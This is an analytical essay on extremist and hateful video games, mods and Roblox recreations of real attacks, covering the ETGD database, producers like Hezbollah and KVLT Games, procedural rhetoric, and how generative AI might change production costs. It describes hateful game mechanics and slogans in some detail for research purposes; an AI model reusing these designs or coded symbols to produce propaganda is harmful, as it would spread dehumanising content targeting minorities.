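# Generative AI and the economics of extremist games and other interactive propaganda

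## What interactive extremist propaganda is and how its economics work

Extremist video games are original games, or altered versions of existing ones, that promote violence against civilians or against people of a particular ethnicity, religion, sex or similar group. They are nearly as old as home computing. In 1986 an anonymous author released a quiz for the Commodore 64 home computer that rewarded players for racist answers about Turkish people in Germany. Neo-Nazi groups, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and many unaffiliated hobbyists have made others since. *30 Years of Trends in Terrorist and Extremist Games* (Thompson and Lamphere-Englund, 2024) catalogued 155 titles from 1982 to 2024 in the Extremist and Terrorist Games Database (ETGD).

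Making a game used to take skill or money, and extremists were often short of both. AI systems can now write game code, draw artwork and synthesise voices on request. Whether that leads to more harm depends on how many people play the resulting games, how playing affects them, and why people make such games.

### Extremism, hate, propaganda and radicalisation

Violent extremism is support for violence against civilians to reach a political, religious or ideological aim. Governments and scholars have never agreed on a definition. The United Nations' *Plan of Action to Prevent Violent Extremism* (2015) calls the phenomenon "without clear definition" and leaves the wording to member states. J. M. Berger's *Extremism* (2018) bases the concept on group identity instead, and says violent extremists believe that their group's success or survival can never be separated from violence against another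 group. Under Berger's definition, war is not automatically extremist, but a genocidal war is. The first definition is easier to apply to a game, because anyone can check whom the player kills and what the game rewards. Berger's helps when a game depicts fighting between armed sides.

Targeted hate is content that dehumanises people for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, and endorses violence against them, with or without a political programme. The category is needed because many hateful games have players shoot members of a minority without promoting any political programme. Discriminatory content that does not endorse violence falls outside the definition. For example, Thompson and Lamphere-Englund describe a modification that removes same-sex marriage from a farming game, which is discriminatory but does not endorse violence.

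According to Robinson and Whittaker's *Playing for Hate?*, scholars generally agree that propaganda is communication meant to move an audience's opinions or behaviour towards a political, social or military goal. Interactive propaganda is propaganda in which the audience takes part. For example, the player of an extremist game carries out violence on screen and the game keeps score, whereas a pamphlet's reader follows an argument.

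Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs or to support or commit extremist violence. Much confusion about games comes from treating radicalisation of opinion and radicalisation of action as one thing. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes them as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about a cause, through sympathisers and those who justify violence for it, to those who feel a personal duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and those who break the law for the cause, to those who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone high in one is not necessarily high in the other.

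McCauley and Moskalenko rely mostly on comparing headcounts. From polls they project that about 50,000 adult Muslims in the United States, and as many in Britain, see suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam as at least sometimes justified. They estimate that each country has perhaps hundreds of jihadist actors. They conclude that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Others join in violence without holding radical ideas, out of love for a friend or a wish for status or revenge. McCauley and Moskalenko concede that some lone attackers seem to go from outrage at an injustice to violence without a group to carry them along.

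Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) make the same distinction in their review, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*. They count support for violence, and even a stated willingness to commit it, as cognitive radicalisation, and only actual involvement as behavioural radicalisation. They could analyse 23 media-related risk factors for the cognitive outcome but only two for the behavioural one. Findings that a medium shifts attitudes are therefore much easier to obtain than findings about violence, and cannot replace them.

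### The forms it takes, and what falls outside

A standalone game is a program that the player downloads and runs by itself. A browser game runs inside a web page. A mod changes the content or rules of an existing game, usually a commercial one. A player-built world is a game or scene that users make inside a platform such as Roblox or Minecraft. *The Frontlines of Extremist Games Reach Beyond the Games Themselves* (Abrams and Stern, 2026) notes that users have recreated the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings in Roblox. *Playful Extremism* (2026), from GNET, an academic network on extremism and technology, covers jihadist identifiers in Roblox games among minors. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, and the chatbots considered here are those their makers have set up to argue for an ideology or speak as an extremist figure.

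Extremists also use games that other people made. The Radicalisation Awareness Network (2021), a European Union body of prevention workers, listed six uses of gaming: producing games, modifying them, chatting inside them, using the platforms around them, borrowing their cultural references, and gamification. GNET (2023) likewise treats new games and mods as a category of their own. *As You Like It* (Schlegel, 2021) uses the standard definition of gamification, the use of game design elements in non-game contexts. One example is forum users talking of beating a mass murderer's "score".

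Among extremists' uses of games, only making and modifying them involves interactive propaganda, a distinction that is partly economic. Someone who recruits teenagers in the chat of a popular shooter doesn't need their own game, so cheaper game production hardly affects them. The remedy for such recruitment is to moderate conversations.

Some cases are hard to classify. The Brussels Times reported in *Violent role-playing in games flagged as tool for terrorism, Europol informs* (2026) that authorities from 16 countries had flagged more than 9,000 links on 47 platforms in an operation against communities that role-play as terrorist organisations in video games. A scene built for others to enter and re-enact an attack is a player-built world, so it counts as interactive propaganda. An ordinary map does not count just because a group acts out a terrorist cell on it.

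### Hard cases

The side the player controls is weak evidence of whether a game is propaganda. In *Wolfenstein 3D*, a commercial shooter from 1992, the player kills Nazis. A 1996 mod kept the shooting but changed the enemies into Black and Jewish characters and added white supremacist symbols to the levels. A war game in which the player commands German troops in a historical battle may be in poor taste or ordinary, but it does not endorse killing civilians. Mods that add Third Reich flags to strategy games are harder to classify, since some players simply want the flags to be historically accurate. The flag alone is not enough to identify a mod as propaganda, but the maker's description of the mod and the material that appears alongside it on its hosting site may be.

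Satire often gives the player a racist role to make that role look absurd or shameful. It isn't propaganda, because its maker doesn't endorse the racism, though some players may enjoy it in earnest. Makers of hateful games also often say they were joking, but a point Robinson and Whittaker make about audiences can help distinguish their games from satire. Extremist games tend to assume that the player already agrees with them. In *Ethnic Cleansing*, which the neo-Nazi National Alliance released in 2002, the player regains health by passing through the organisation's symbol, but the game never explains the symbol or tries to show that racism is correct. A satirist can't assume such agreement, because players need to see that racism is the target.

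Games told from the side of an armed group cause the most disagreement. *Under Ash*, a Syrian game from the early 2000s, puts the player among Palestinians fighting Israeli soldiers. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund acknowledge that its makers took care not to reward attacks on civilians, so by the civilian test it is a partisan war game. *Special Force* (2003) is easier to classify because Hezbollah made it and, according to the same researchers, it features political assassinations of civilians.

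*Fursan al-Aqsa* (2022) falls between them. Its developer, Nidal Nijm, has said that he supports no political organisation and opposes killing civilians, and two of the three in-game awards that Abrams and Stern list are for killing Israeli soldiers. But a 2024 addition took its title from Hamas's name for the attack of 7 October 2023, in which the attackers killed hundreds of civilians, and Nijm invited players to "relive" that day. In October 2026 he made Yahya Sinwar, who helped plan the attack, a playable hero, and the third award is for completing the final Gaza mission as Sinwar. The game's celebration of the attack outweighs Nijm's denials, so it meets the definition, though someone who considered only the shooting could reasonably conclude that it does not.

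Whether a game's maker is sincere or only wants to provoke hardly matters for classification. In 2020 the online store Steam removed seven far-right and white supremacist games by one studio, mainly because it judged them to be "troll" titles. Even when meant as a provocation, a game that invites people to kill members of a minority for a laugh dehumanises them and endorses the violence. No extremist group made *Custer's Revenge* (1982), in which the player scores by raping a Native American woman, but the ETGD includes it as targeted hate. Games that shock without targeting anyone in particular fall outside the category. Motive does help explain why people make these games, because a provocateur may count public outrage as the reward.

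School-shooting games fit this category least well. The ETGD includes 12 of them on the grounds that they dehumanise students for their age and their presence in schools. That argument is weak because the list of protected characteristics accompanying the database's definition does not include age. The better reason to include them is that several kinds of attackers study and copy earlier massacres, whatever cause they claim.

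### What generative tools can produce

Generative AI tools produce material from a description in ordinary language. For a game, they can write the code that moves characters and keeps score. They can also draw images, build 3D models, compose music, imitate voices, and write dialogue, storylines or a sales page in several languages. A coding agent also runs the program it writes and corrects the errors, working over many steps with little human help.

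In October 2026 people were posting videos of game "mashups" made with Anthropic's AI model Claude by laying one game over another. VGC's *AI game mashup videos on social media spark debate and backlash* (2026) describes them as rudimentary. Mod makers had adopted AI tools earlier. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund found several mods on one site popular with the far right whose makers had used AI to replace women's voices or add dialogue.

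Some of these systems run on their developer's computers, where the developer can refuse requests and close accounts. Others are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

### Two relations

The harm that extremist games do through their players comes down to a sum:

*Total influence = the sum, over all titles, of players × effect per player.*

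The effect per player is the average change in a player's beliefs or behaviour that the title causes. Effects on beliefs and on violence need to be calculated separately, for the reasons McCauley and Moskalenko give. Suppose, for illustration, that a title with 10,000 players led one in a hundred, or 100 people, to start justifying violence. Nobody knows whether McCauley and Moskalenko's ratio of ideas to action would hold for these players, but if it did, about one of the 100 would ever act.

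A game's average effect on its players can be zero, or negative if it disgusts more people than it attracts. It can also be small because the players already agree with the message. Robinson and Whittaker think committed sympathisers are the main audience for most of these games. The closest experimental evidence covers extremist and similar media generally, and it suggests small effects. In the four experiments that Wolfowicz and colleagues combined, a single exposure raised measures of radical attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error that included zero.

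We therefore learn little from a count of titles alone. If the effect per player is equal, 800 games with 50 players each have the same total effect as one game with 40,000. If the 800 games only divide up an audience that was already playing something similar, the total effect may not rise.

Viewers need to be counted separately from players. Anyone can watch *Fursan al-Aqsa* on YouTube without buying it. *The Virtual Recreation of Extremist Violence on TikTok* (2026), from the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), documents videos in which people re-enact white supremacist attacks inside BONELAB, a virtual reality game. One player's videos can reach many viewers, but watching differs from playing, and there's no good reason to assume it has the same effect.

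The other relation concerns the person deciding whether to make a game:

*A producer makes a title when value placed on its audience + income > production cost + distribution cost.*

The value placed on the audience is what reaching those people is worth to the producer, in converts, status, amusement or outrage. Since most titles in the ETGD are free, this is usually the only significant term on the left-hand side. Income can still matter. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund cite an estimate that *Fursan al-Aqsa* had grossed about $67,900 on Steam, which would leave roughly $47,500 after the store's reported 30% cut.

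Production cost, the money and labour that go into the first working copy, has already shaped what extremists make. Robinson and Whittaker, drawing on the terrorism scholar Miron Lakomy, attribute the shift from standalone games to mods partly to sympathisers' lack of skills and resources, and partly to the time saved by modifying an existing game.

Distribution cost is what it takes to get a title to players, including the risk of removal or prosecution. Producers sometimes tone down the message to get distribution. After Steam restricted *Heimat Defender*, a game that a German extremist group had funded and promoted, the game's developer released a more covert title in 2024, which Steam carried.

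Generative tools most directly affect production cost, and how much that matters depends on the producer's other costs and on what the audience and income are worth to them. Suppose a producer values a game's audience and income at $2,000 in total, and the game would cost $10,000 to produce and $1,000 to distribute. If tools cut the production cost to $500, the game gets made. If distribution cost $3,000, it would not be made even if production were free. Cheaper tools therefore add only the titles that are worth making at the new cost but were not at the old one. Many of these will come from people who expected few players, so the added titles may well have smaller audiences than existing ones. An organisation with a large following but no programmers is a worrying exception, because its games could reach many players.

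The tools could also change the remaining terms, though the direction is less certain. They might lower distribution cost by making it easy to release a slightly different copy after each removal. They might raise the effect per player through better-made games or chatbots that adapt their arguments to each player. They might lower the value of each audience, since many new games, most of them with no political content, compete for the same players' time.

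## The record of extremist games and mods since the 1980s

Whether cheaper tools will add much to the supply of extremist games depends partly on what people made without them. The fullest account is the ETGD, compiled by Emily Thompson of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, and Galen Lamphere-Englund of the Extremism and Gaming Research Network, an association of researchers and practitioners. They started from titles that earlier studies had named or that network members had raised in meetings over the previous four years, then searched the open web from August 2023 to August 2024.

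A title qualified for the database if its content, its promotional material or someone behind it, such as the developer or publisher, supported violent extremism or targeted hate. The researchers also included games that came from, or glorified, an organisation on the terrorist lists of Canada, Britain, the United States or the United Nations. So a children's alphabet app that Islamic State released in 2016 belongs in the database whatever its lessons contain. The two researchers checked each other's entries and gave every title one broad category and up to two narrower tags.

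### What the database contains

The far right accounts for 101 of the 155 titles, jihadists for 24 and the far left for one, an anarchist shooter from 2018. The remaining 29 fall under "other", including the 12 school-massacre titles. By format, 81 are standalone games, 53 are mods and 21 run in a browser. The researchers searched for both anarchist and Marxist-Leninist games, and they link the shortage of far-left titles to the decline of far-left violence since the 1970s.

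Among the narrower tags, white supremacist (41 titles), racist (35) and neo-Nazi (32) are the most common, while only 10 titles are tagged antisemitic. That number is probably low because each title can have at most two tags, since several of the best-known neo-Nazi games have the player kill Jews.

Adding up the yearly counts gives this picture:

| Period | Titles | Average per year | Busiest year |
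|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1999 | 10 | 0.6 | 2 titles in each of three years |
| 2000–2009 | 40 | 4 | 2006 (11) |
| 2010–2019 | 44 | 4.4 | 2017 (9) |
| 2020–summer 2024 | 61 | about 13 | 2024 (20) |

Thompson and Lamphere-Englund's yearly counts of titles rise and fall, although they write that the number has risen year on year. They count 11 titles in 2006, and no year after that until 2016 had more than five. The count reached nine in 2017, fell to one in 2019 and jumped to 14 in 2020. It was six in each of the next two years, then 15 in 2023 and 20 in 2024, even though the search ended that August.

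The numbers are small enough that a single producer can account for much of a year's total. The studio whose "troll" games Steam removed released all seven of them in 2020, so if the database includes them all, they make up half of that year's total. At least two of the 11 titles from 2006 were minor games, a neo-Nazi *Pong* and a neo-Nazi football game.

### What the counts miss

The steep rise at the end is partly due to when people were looking. The network's meetings supplied names from about 2020, when the rise begins, and the dedicated search took place in 2023 and 2024. Those two years account for 35 of the 155 entries. A hobbyist's mod from 2004 whose hosting site closed long ago had little chance of being included. The researchers could not fully access 37 of the titles they listed, and two more were never released. Some of the growth is probably real, since mods have become easier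 to make, but we can't tell how much from the database.

The dataset is also limited by language, because Thompson and Lamphere-Englund searched mainly in English, took German titles from existing archives and made only partial searches in Arabic and Farsi. They expect to find more in French, Russian, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and several other languages. The four-to-one ratio of far-right to jihadist titles therefore applies only to games that English-speaking researchers could find. The country counts have the same limit. They traced 47 titles to the United States and no more than four to any other country, but the countries they list cover only 70 of the 155 titles.

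The database also excludes player-built worlds in Roblox and Minecraft, which are planned for a later edition. Even for mods, the total depends heavily on the definition used. A single site popular with the far right hosted about 307 mods, almost six times as many as the whole database. Many of the site's mods only delete Pride flags or replace women's voices, which is not targeted hate as defined here.

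Some of the database's entries are open to dispute. It lists two 1982 games that cast the player as Custer, *Custer's Revenge* and *General Re-Treat*, and without them the record would begin in 1986. A 2024 game from the American broadcaster Alex Jones has the player shoot thinly disguised caricatures of Anthony Fauci, Bill Gates, George Soros and others. It draws on conspiracy theories with antisemitic origins, but its targets are mostly famous individuals, and a critic could call it crude political comedy. Removing these three games and all 12 school-massacre titles would leave 140 entries, about 70 percent of them far right, so the disputes affect the starting date more than the overall picture.

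The figure of 155 was still standard at the end of 2026. Abrams and Stern used it that December, and the same number appears on the European Commission's page on Thompson and Lamphere-Englund.

### Organisations that published games

Anonymous hobbyists made some of the earliest titles, including the 1986 quiz. *Gamifying Extremism* (2024), a study by the private intelligence company Nisos, notes that early extremist games could spread only as far as groups could hand out physical copies, as neo-Nazis in Germany and Austria did with the concentration-camp simulation *KZ Manager*. Organisations with mail-order businesses therefore had an advantage.

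The National Alliance released *Ethnic Cleansing* through its record label, Resistance Records, on Martin Luther King Day in 2002. Players choose to be a skinhead or a Klansman, pick a neo-Nazi soundtrack, and shoot caricatures of Black, Latino and Jewish people before a final fight with the prime minister of Israel. In a video that came with the game, William Pierce, the group's leader, called on professors, soldiers, police officers and scientists to join. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund consider the game's graphics and length exceptional for an extremist title of the time. Free game engines, the ready-made software that handles movement and graphics, had recently made it possible for amateurs to build such games.

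A year later the label published *White Law*, which drew on *The Turner Diaries*, the 1978 novel that inspired the Oklahoma City bomber. Its hero is a former police officer who shoots characters drawn as racial stereotypes after a mayor sets up an all-minority police force. Other American groups made cheaper games. Gerhard Lauck, a neo-Nazi in Nebraska, offered simple games on his website, including *SA Mann*, a reworked *Pac-Man*. The Westboro Baptist Church, known for its hatred of gay people, produced a puzzle game in 2002, and the National Socialist Movement released a game in 2006.

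Hezbollah made extremist games for longer than any other group. Its first title, *Quds Kid* (2000), was a mod of the shooter *Counter-Strike*, and the researchers could not obtain a copy. In *Special Force* (2003) and its 2007 sequel, the player fights Israel. The two games came out around and after the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, when other makers were also producing games about the conflict. An earlier example is a British studio's 1999 religious quiz for children, in which each correct answer earned a rock to throw at retreating Israeli tanks.

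In *Holy Defence* (2018), Hezbollah fighters battle Islamic State in Syria, and the story presents them as protectors of innocent civilians. Judged only by its targets, it is an ordinary war game, and someone who knew nothing about its publisher might struggle to say what was wrong with it. It belongs in the database because Hezbollah made it and it glorifies the organisation. Hezbollah released its games in Arabic, English and Farsi, and its spokesmen said at launch that they wanted to reach supporters abroad as well as at home. Iran's state-sponsored *Missile Strike* (2015) is a more straightforward case because it promotes the bombing of cities.

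The Sunni jihadist groups put less work into games. According to The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, al-Qaeda's media wing turned *Quest for Saddam*, a game from a Californian company, into *Quest for Bush*, with the American president as the last opponent. The centre also reports that Islamic State reworked *Grand Theft Auto*. Islamic State had an alphabet app for young children, which reached Google's app store before being removed. The group was then governing territory and running schools, so teaching materials made as much sense for it as a shooter.

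### KVLT Games and Nidal Nijm

By the 2010s many extremists had turned to mods, and a growing share of new standalone games came from tiny studios. KVLT Games, in Austria, is the clearest case of a studio that works closely with a political movement without formally belonging to it. It works with the Identitarians, a European far-right network that opposes immigration in the name of preserving each people's ethnic identity.

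The studio's first game, *Heimat Defender: Rebellion*, came out in September 2020 and is set in 2084. The German anti-immigrant organisation Ein Prozent ("One Percent") funded it and said it was downloaded more than 8,000 times in the first 24 hours. GNET (2020) described the game as part of the Identitarians' long-term strategy to make ideas such as "remigration", the return of immigrants and often their descendants, acceptable to the public, and to attract young people with content that feels like rebellion. Türker and Gök (2024), in *Video Games and Radical Movements*, found hostility to multiculturalism, immigration, globalism and sexual minorities throughout the game, and concluded that its ideology and characters make violence against opponents look legitimate.

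*The Great Rebellion* followed in February 2024. The player saves Europe by defeating bosses that represent Black people, LGBTQ+ people, vaccines and AI fact-checkers. Nisos found that the studio's headquarters were in the same building as an Identitarian social club, and argued that the studio had replaced open political messages with memes and obscure satire so that moderators would miss the political message.

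Nisos, which sells monitoring services, infers the studio's intention mainly by comparing the two games. The inference is still plausible, because Steam restricted the explicit game and later carried the vaguer one. This part of the far right had also used coded messages before. The German researcher Möbus describes the New Right, the wider network to which the Identitarians belong, as making a show of its distance from historical Nazism while carrying on its basic ideas. Even *Heimat Defender*, though explicit, did not openly celebrate genocide as the neo-Nazi games of the 1990s had.

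Nidal Nijm, the Brazilian developer of *Fursan al-Aqsa*, has no known organisation behind him. Abrams and Stern trace how his game changed. Nijm has said that his father once belonged to Fatah, the Palestinian nationalist party, and fought in the Lebanese civil war. In 2020 he credited his father with advice on guerrilla warfare and with changes that made the early story "more nationalist and less religious". Later versions moved in the opposite direction. He replaced the music with what he said were songs from Hamas's military wing, and in 2026 he told players that YouTube would recognise the songs as terrorist material. The October 2026 update, which made Yahya Sinwar playable, also added a Gaza mission and two Hamas weapons, one named after the organisation's founder.

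In 404 Media's *Steam Removes Oct 7 Game at Request of UK Counter-Terrorism Unit*, Nijm argued that his game does nothing unusual, comparing it with *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*, a blockbuster in which American soldiers kill Iraqis. The trailer for his 2024 update shows fighters executing a kneeling Israeli soldier. Nijm said that he made the scene only to provoke Zionists, and that the game itself penalises players who kill unarmed soldiers. The reporter, who had reviewed games for years and thought this one very bad, partly agreed with him, because *Call of Duty* also dehumanises its Iraqi enemies, but noted that Nijm's update re-enacts an attack barely a year old, in a war that was still going on.

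Commercial war games do deserve that criticism. But Nijm has also invited players to hunt "zionists" with a sniper rifle "just like in real life". After writing that, he can't easily claim that his game is just another shooter.

### Recreations of real attacks

The school-massacre games in the ETGD let players re-enact, as the gunman, the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, Dawson College in 2006 and Virginia Tech in 2007. One of the Columbine killers made mods for the shooter *Doom*, and Thompson and Lamphere-Englund found his levels still popular on forums whose users fantasise about school shootings. Since the levels are science fiction, with aliens and space bases, their appeal there plainly comes from who made them.

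Much of this activity has since moved to games that let users build their own scenes, which the ETGD does not yet cover. *The Dark Side of Roblox*, from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes a group of developers who built detailed Roblox versions of the shootings at Columbine, Uvalde and Parkland. In the Uvalde map, the developers programmed child characters to hide under desks or play dead. Players must eventually die fighting the police or kill themselves. The group belongs to what its followers call the True Crime Community, an online subculture fascinated by mass murderers, although the group's leaders have tried to distance themselves from that label and deny glorifying violence.

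Its core following was small, with about 500 members on a private chat server and 800 in its Roblox community. TikTok users shared footage of the maps with many others, and commenters often asked where to play.

Games and mods also recreate white supremacist attacks. Besides the Roblox versions of the Christchurch shootings, GNET (2025) reports that 4chan users allegedly showed off attempts to replicate and role-play that attack in *Arma 3*, a military simulation. The ADL found a recreation of the 2022 Buffalo shooting, whose perpetrator set out to kill Black people, in *Garry's Mod*, a game for building and experimenting. The BONELAB videos that GPAHE documented in October 2026 reproduce the attackers' weapons, the locations and neo-Nazi symbols, and some simulate attacks on schools or on LGBTQ+ people. The ADL worries that players drawn by the gore will look for the killers' manifestos.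 This is possible, but the ADL gives no example of a player who did.

Other builders recreate historical atrocities. In 2022 Roblox removed a simulation of Nazi gas chambers in which the user pressed a button marked "execute", according to The Forward, a Jewish American newspaper. Its reporter later entered another camp on the platform, where another user shot the reporter's character. GNET (2025) describes a mock Holocaust world in Minecraft, along with copies of mass-shooting sites and "shooter training" simulators. LBC, a British radio station, reports recreations of the 7 October attack. On Roblox, GNET also found that jihadist builders had recreated the caliphate Islamic State once ruled and that players could dress their characters in the group's emblem. *Rebuilding the Reich*, a briefing by the Online Hate Prevention Institute in Australia, describes a 16-year-old in Singapore who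 used Roblox footage to make Islamic State videos.

These are mostly single finds. The best attempt at a more systematic study is Schlegel's *Youth Radicalisation in the Gaming Sphere* (2025). Her team at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt collected 350 Roblox posts and profiles between April and June 2025. They coded 206 as antisemitic, 175 as far right and eight as jihadist, with some items in more than one group. The team searched specifically for hateful material, so the figures don't measure how common it is on the platform, which has 380 million monthly users.

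The 350 items also include usernames, clothing for characters and discussion groups, so they are not a count of playable propaganda. The team found several replicas of extermination camps and a world advertised as Houthi military training (the Houthis are a Yemeni armed movement). It judged the far-right worlds by their titles and did not analyse the gameplay. There is not yet an equivalent of the ETGD for player-built worlds, though these may be where most children would come across this kind of material.

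### The teenage neo-Nazi groups on Roblox

GPAHE's *Online Neo-Nazi Group Using Children’s Video Games For Recruiting And Propaganda* (October 2025) describes the "Blueshirts", a group led by teenagers and modelled on Patriot Front, an American neo-Nazi organisation known for uniformed marches. The Blueshirts stage digital protests on Roblox, harass other players and circulate extremist content, sometimes targeting children as young as five.

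The Blueshirts had a predecessor, Patriot Youth, which GPAHE exposed in January 2024. According to GPAHE's *New Investigation Uncovers Monetized Extremist Material On Roblox*, Patriot Youth also began with teenagers who copied Patriot Front's activities inside Roblox. It gathered several offshoots, one of them modelled on the terrorist Atomwaffen Division. Some users of a related Roblox election game called for the elimination of LGBTQ people and the return of slavery. Roblox removed the group's content and the election game after GPAHE's 2024 report, but by the following year the Blueshirts were doing much the same thing.

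Patriot Youth had consequences offline. At least one member appears to have joined Patriot Front. Members also worked twice with the Tennessee branch of the Active Clubs, a neo-Nazi network built around combat training. They arranged an interview between the branch's leader and a mayoral candidate, and later harassed a university book club.

But most of this was ordinary organising that happened to take place in a game, so cheaper game production would change little for such a group. It is also unclear from GPAHE's account whether Roblox drew these teenagers into neo-Nazism or gave existing sympathisers somewhere to meet.

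### Individuals for organisations, codes for swastikas

Over four decades, small studios and individuals have largely replaced extremist organisations as the makers of extremist games, and coded symbols have replaced open ones. Both trends hold up, with qualifications.

Evidence about who made these games comes from individual cases, because Thompson and Lamphere-Englund recorded who was responsible for each title but published no tally by type of producer. The National Alliance, Hezbollah and Islamic State dominate the best-known titles from 2002 to 2018, while KVLT Games, Nijm and the makers of *Angry Goy II* (2018) stand out after that. The later pattern partly resembles the early period, when hobbyists made the 1986 quiz and many of the mods. Organisations mattered most when producers had to press and post discs, and downloads removed much of that advantage.

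Organisations are still involved, though. Ein Prozent's payment for *Heimat Defender* suggests a newer role for them as sponsors, supplying money and publicity while others make the games.

The shift to coded references depends on where a game is published. *The Great Rebellion* had to be accepted by a mainstream store, but makers who publish elsewhere don't face that pressure. One space shooter from 2021 has a swastika in its title, and soon after a remastered *Tomb Raider* came out in 2024, a mod let players turn its heroine into a Nazi who gives the Hitler salute. But *Fursan al-Aqsa* has become more explicit over time even though it is on Steam, which blocks it in some countries and still sells it in others. Counting coded and open titles by place of publication would test how much the stores' rules explain, and the ETGD already records most of the data needed.

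## How a game conveys an ideology

A game can convey an ideology through symbols such as a swastika, much as a poster does, but it also has rules, which a poster lacks. The rules determine what the player can do, what earns points and what ends the attempt, and a designer can choose them to suggest that the world works in a certain way.

Ian Bogost, a game designer and scholar, discussed procedural rhetoric in *Persuasive Games* (2007). *The Rhetoric of Video Games* (Bogost, 2008) defines it as "the practice of using processes persuasively", as oratory uses words and visual rhetoric uses images. One of his examples is *The McDonald's Videogame*, by the Italian art collective Molleindustria, in which the player runs the pastures, slaughterhouse, restaurant and head office of a burger company. Feeding cattle growth hormones or bulldozing rainforest brings complaints, which the player can settle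 with lobbying and bribes. A player who tries to run the company honestly can't succeed for long, so the game conveys that the business depends on corruption without anyone in it having to say so.

Robinson and Whittaker applied this idea to extremist games. They argue that earlier researchers had mostly described what these games look and sound like and paid too little attention to what the player does in them.

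### The means of persuasion

Most extremist games cast the player as the attacker. Treanor, Schweizer and colleagues write in *Proceduralist Readings* that players usually take the viewpoint of whoever they control, even someone they dislike. For example, a game in which the player controls a politician who steals votes while dodging reporters is mainly about the politician's wish not to get caught.

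A game shows its ideology most openly in its choice of victims. Andrew Selepak's study of 28 racist games, in the Journal of Criminal Justice and Popular Culture (2010), found that most promoted extreme violence against Black and Jewish people, whom the player had to hurt or kill to advance. Other makers remove the people they dislike or limit their roles. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund list mods that take away the option of Black skin, and one that makes women less likely to become politicians or generals in a game about ancient Rome. Removing people shows the player a world without them and involves no violence that might put players off.

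A game can also convey an ideology through the actions it leaves out. Robinson and Whittaker argue that when a group's games offer only shooting, they imply that violence is the way to reach the group's aims. They apply this even to *Under Ash*, which has no courts or negotiations. That seems hasty, since hardly any commercial shooter has them either. Missing actions are better evidence of ideology when the makers designed the rules themselves.

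Games that look alike can differ in what they reward and punish. *Counter-Strike* encourages players to kill as many opponents as possible. In *America's Army*, a recruiting game that the US Army released in 2002, players who shoot the drill sergeant are put in a cell, and those who break the rules of engagement risk losing "Honor" points that are hard to earn. Treanor and colleagues add that players assume a rising score is good unless its label indicates otherwise. In one game about bank bailouts, the player earns 100 points for each banker unloaded onto the taxpayers. If the score were labeled "taxpayer burden", players would see the same points as criticism of what they were doing.

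Players learn to fear whatever makes them lose. Bogost's *Frame and Metaphor in Political Games* describes *Vigilance 1.0*, an art game in which the player watches surveillance screens and reports offences from littering to prostitution. Every offence the player misses makes society more depraved, so the player can never safely stop watching. The artist wanted to make players uneasy about surveillance, but someone who believed in constant surveillance could have written the same rule in earnest.

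A game's symbols, music and text can convey an ideology regardless of its rules. Hezbollah's *Special Force* shows pictures of the group's dead fighters where the credits would normally be. Several far-right games use "fashwave", which combines 1980s-style synthesiser music and graphics with fascist imagery. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund think this style appeals to nostalgia for a time when the player's group was supposedly dominant. The price of *Ethnic Cleansing*, $14.88, refers to a 14-word slogan and 88 precepts by the white supremacist terrorist David Lane.

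The community around a game has values of its own. Bogost's example is *Animal Crossing*, a game about village life. Its fans run a website where experienced players "adopt" newcomers, a custom that is not part of the game. Similarly, most of the extremist games Selepak studied came from white power music sites, so people who found them there probably already knew the symbols. Many of the playthroughs posted online, by contrast, come from gamers criticising the games.

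### Three designs

In *KZ Manager*, the player runs a concentration camp, abbreviated "KZ" in German. In the 1990 version for the Amiga home computer, one of several, the prisoners are Turkish, apparently to get around German laws concerning the Holocaust. The player buys and sells them as slaves and buys gas to murder them, aiming for the most profit and the most deaths. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund compare the trading to a lemonade-stand game.

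In at least one version, forced labour brings in money, while gas and the disposal of bodies cost money. Killing raises a "public opinion" score, which falls if the player goes too long without an execution. The player therefore has to balance murder against labour. The rules treat prisoners as stock and imply that ordinary people outside the camp want them dead. A player has to act on both ideas to keep the camp open, so the game doesn't need to argue for either in its text.

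*The McDonald's Videogame*, like *KZ Manager*, is a management game in which the public reacts to what the player does. Outsiders punish the player for abuses in *The McDonald's Videogame*, but for killing too little in *KZ Manager*. The player's role matters as much as what the game punishes. Airminded's *The limits of play*, by a historian, describes a possible simulation of a camp's economy from a prisoner's side. The player would start with a daily ration and the clothes they were wearing, and see what a week of working, saving, begging or stealing brought. Their aim would be to survive the camp instead of running it.

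*SA Mann* (2001), named after the Nazi party's stormtroopers, is much simpler. In *Pac-Man* the player clears dots from a maze while ghosts give chase. In Gerhard Lauck's copy the player delivers Nazi leaflets to houses, and Jews who have left their ghetto replace the ghosts. The borrowed rules happen to suit one Nazi claim, since they make the stormtrooper the one being chased. Otherwise they have little to do with Nazism, because delivering a leaflet works the same way as eating a dot, whatever the leaflet says.

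The title of *Angry Goy II* (2018) uses "goy", a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew that white nationalists have adopted. The player picks one of 21 characters, including the founder of the American Nazi Party, and tries to rescue a kidnapped Donald Trump. To finish a level, the player must kill everyone in it. Raw Story's *'Crying Nazi' releases video game where users play Richard Spencer* (2018) reports that the levels include a gay club and a news network.

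Diggit Magazine's *Play and metapolitics in Angry Goy II* describes the game as a standard arcade shooter with new pictures, in which only a few parts of the design convey an ideology. The levels lead up to a final opponent drawn as an antisemitic caricature, so the player's progress follows a conspiracy theory in which Jews direct everyone else. Enemies also insult the hero for being white, male or straight, and the hero can't reply. This fits the far-right complaint that white men aren't allowed to speak up for themselves, though Diggit Magazine thinks the effect was probably unintended, and silent heroes are common in action games.

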